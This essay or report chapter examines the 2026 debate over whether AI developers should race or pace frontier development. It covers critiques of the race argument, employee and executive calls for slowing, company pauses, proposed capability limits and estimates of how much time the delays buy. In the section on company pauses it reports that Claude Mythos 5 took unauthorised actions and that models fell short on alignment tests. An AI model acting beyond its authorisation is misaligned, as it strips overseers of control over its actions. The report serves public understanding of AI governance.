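In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares Alexander's essay with a blunt post by an American technology entrepreneur who wants his own side to win. Buterin writes that Alexander is far more thoughtful, but that in practice the two recommend the same thing: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

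Buterin argues against Alexander using a distinction from one of Alexander's earlier essays, between tools that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and tools that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group, because a reckless company that sincerely thinks itself careful can follow Plan C as easily as a careful one. He prefers a rule close to the golden rule, that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. If every developer that trusted itself tried to get ahead, everyone would be racing.

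In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander favours bargaining, but if it fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He argues that although war is evil, nobody should ask Ukraine to stop fighting unilaterally or tell good people to desert its army, and that a country shouldn't destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

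Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group is arming to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group. In another, your company works on AI safety while a different company is building a doomsday device. Your company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

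Each comparison assumes a different answer to the main factual question, which is how hard alignment is. Ukraine's weapons chiefly endanger its invaders, so Alexander's example fits if the careful company can control what it builds. Pace's example of a doomsday device, which kills everyone no matter who owns it, fits if nobody can control the technology.

Buterin's objection depends less on that. It shows why a company's belief in its own virtue can't settle the matter for anyone else. OpenAI's founders believed they were better than Google, and Anthropic's believed the same about OpenAI. Some developers may still be more careful than others, and a company that really is better may do some good by winning. Outsiders might be persuaded of that by evidence that a rival could check, such as test results or the reports of embedded evaluators.

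### What employees and chief executives asked for

People at the companies have publicly asked for a slowdown, so the race arguments have not made the idea unthinkable. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automated AI research, its abilities could outgrow anyone's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing that automation. Newspapers gave different totals because the number of signatures grew, reaching 1,386 by September.

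The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. Managers who had the authority to slow their own companies were asking a government to help them do it.

That summer the signatories asked for the means to arrange a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to disagreeing. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. These employees could easily imagine the whole field slowing down, but most of the published comments don't consider whether one company might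 slow down first.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on the morning of Saturday, September 12, and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. The companies and governments of democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and those governments would finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed on the need to slow down, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

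Rivals agreed within a day, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that they would never cooperate. But they gave up nothing by agreeing, because Amodei had said he wanted pacing to preserve the companies' commercial advantage and America's lead.

On September 29 Nvidia signed the White House accord, despite Huang's objections. Two months later Amodei was still asking for a law to limit the speed of AI development, so the accord evidently hadn't set a binding limit.

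### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training. In August, the journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI had put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied what Sam Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". On September 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents that led to this pause, Claude Mythos 5 took actions nobody had authorised.

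Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also assigned its pretraining researchers to work on security and safeguards, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security standards before returning to its usual work. Irving recommended something similar two months later, but Anthropic's pause was a response to its own failures and didn't depend on what rivals did.

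OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice that month. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI held back the finished model even though it had said for years that it faced fierce competition.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that AI can't design its own successors faster than people can understand them.

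Neither company collapsed or lost its place at the frontier, which counts against the idea that a careful developer can't slow down at all without failing or falling behind. But these delays lasted weeks, and other work continued, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer, but each had recently had trouble with its own models, so the pauses are little evidence of whether rivals follow when one company pauses. It is too early to know whether anyone will match Anthropic's six-week pause.

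### OpenAI's proposed limits

Also on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a company be required to show its safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

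Companies would need a way to tell when they had reached a limit. A week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes directly from the pretraining loss that OpenAI had just made public:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower number means a better model.

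Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve models by reinforcement learning after pretraining, and he thought a limit on perplexity would push them to do more of it. This objection is sound, because if two companies stopped at the same perplexity and one then spent ten times as much on reinforcement learning, their models would differ greatly in capability despite meeting the same limit.

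Zarkesh had predicted reasonable objections of this kind, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's position influenced this one. But alongside Kaplan's criticism, Anthropic also published its figures within two weeks of OpenAI's. This is the clearest case that autumn of one company going first and another following, though disclosing a number is much easier than stopping work.

### How much time did Anthropic buy?

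Lifland's AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because a training run is only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, and the run will benefit from those improvements when it starts.

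The 14-day wait could achieve more if Anthropic repeated it for each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made their own calculation using the AI Futures Project's model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The table compares their results with Lifland's.

| Wait before a new model does capabilities research | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
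|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Even the longer wait provides less than a year of extra time, because researchers can meanwhile use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so an error in it would affect both. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wanted an extra year or two. They estimate that the wait he wants in law would provide about a third of a year, and the one Anthropic has adopted about a tenth.

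The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and that the only sensible thing was to stop the car.

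A delay can be valuable for reasons other than the number of days gained. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to find a serious security hole, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. Lifland also sees some value in practising, since a company that has never used a waiting period won't know how to run a longer one. Anthropic made the change without waiting for anyone else, which people who make race arguments say companies shouldn't do.

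### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics note that developers kept releasing new models. OpenAI shelved one model but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, little more than a month after the shelved model's planned release date. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Customers may hardly have noticed a slowdown.

They also find the timing suspicious. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed confidentially to go public. A commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted how close together these events were.

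Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger but thinks nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose heavy penalties, and a visiting evaluator cannot.

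Some critics go further and call the warnings a trick to promote the product or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

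This is a good answer to the charge that the fear is fake, but it doesn't resolve Karpf's complaint. A person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the safety measures that burden him least. Amodei's waiting period would slow automated research at every company without changing who was ahead. OpenAI chose a metric based on pretraining just after publishing impressive pretraining results. Neither fact proves that self-interest guided the choice, since people naturally propose what they understand best.

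The best reply to the sceptics is that some of these steps cost money. Anthropic's engineers stopped building features that customers would have paid for, and OpenAI gave up a planned release and postponed its sale of shares. In August, Heath thought that if OpenAI had been a public company, pausing its largest training run might have caused a strong stock market reaction.

Anthropic was a public company by November 30. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay and the waiting period. One morning's price is weak evidence. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project found. Still, the rise gives Anthropic less reason to say that investors would punish it for a somewhat longer delay.

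### What pacing leaves intact

Pacing changes the closing-window argument more than the other two. Amodei now treats the shortage of time as a reason to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agree with him, at least in public. Their agreement should also weaken the belief that no one else takes the danger seriously.

The argument for staying ahead would still apply almost unchanged if all companies faced a common limit. Altman and Brockman praise competition, which they say drives progress and prevents any one company from gaining too much power, and they say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their limits are on how capable AI may become, so a company could still race to reach each limit before its rivals.

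In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is still running two races and drawing its rivals into both. It races to build superintelligence so that it will have more influence in the race to the top. He doesn't think the influence is worth it, because even the best safety practices in the industry seem badly inadequate to him. Amodei could answer that the new speed limits would slow the race to superintelligence without slowing the race to the top, but for now they bind only Anthropic, and only for 14 days at a time.

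Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Lifland first wants a pause in AI research, as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then have the United States make a determined attempt to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.
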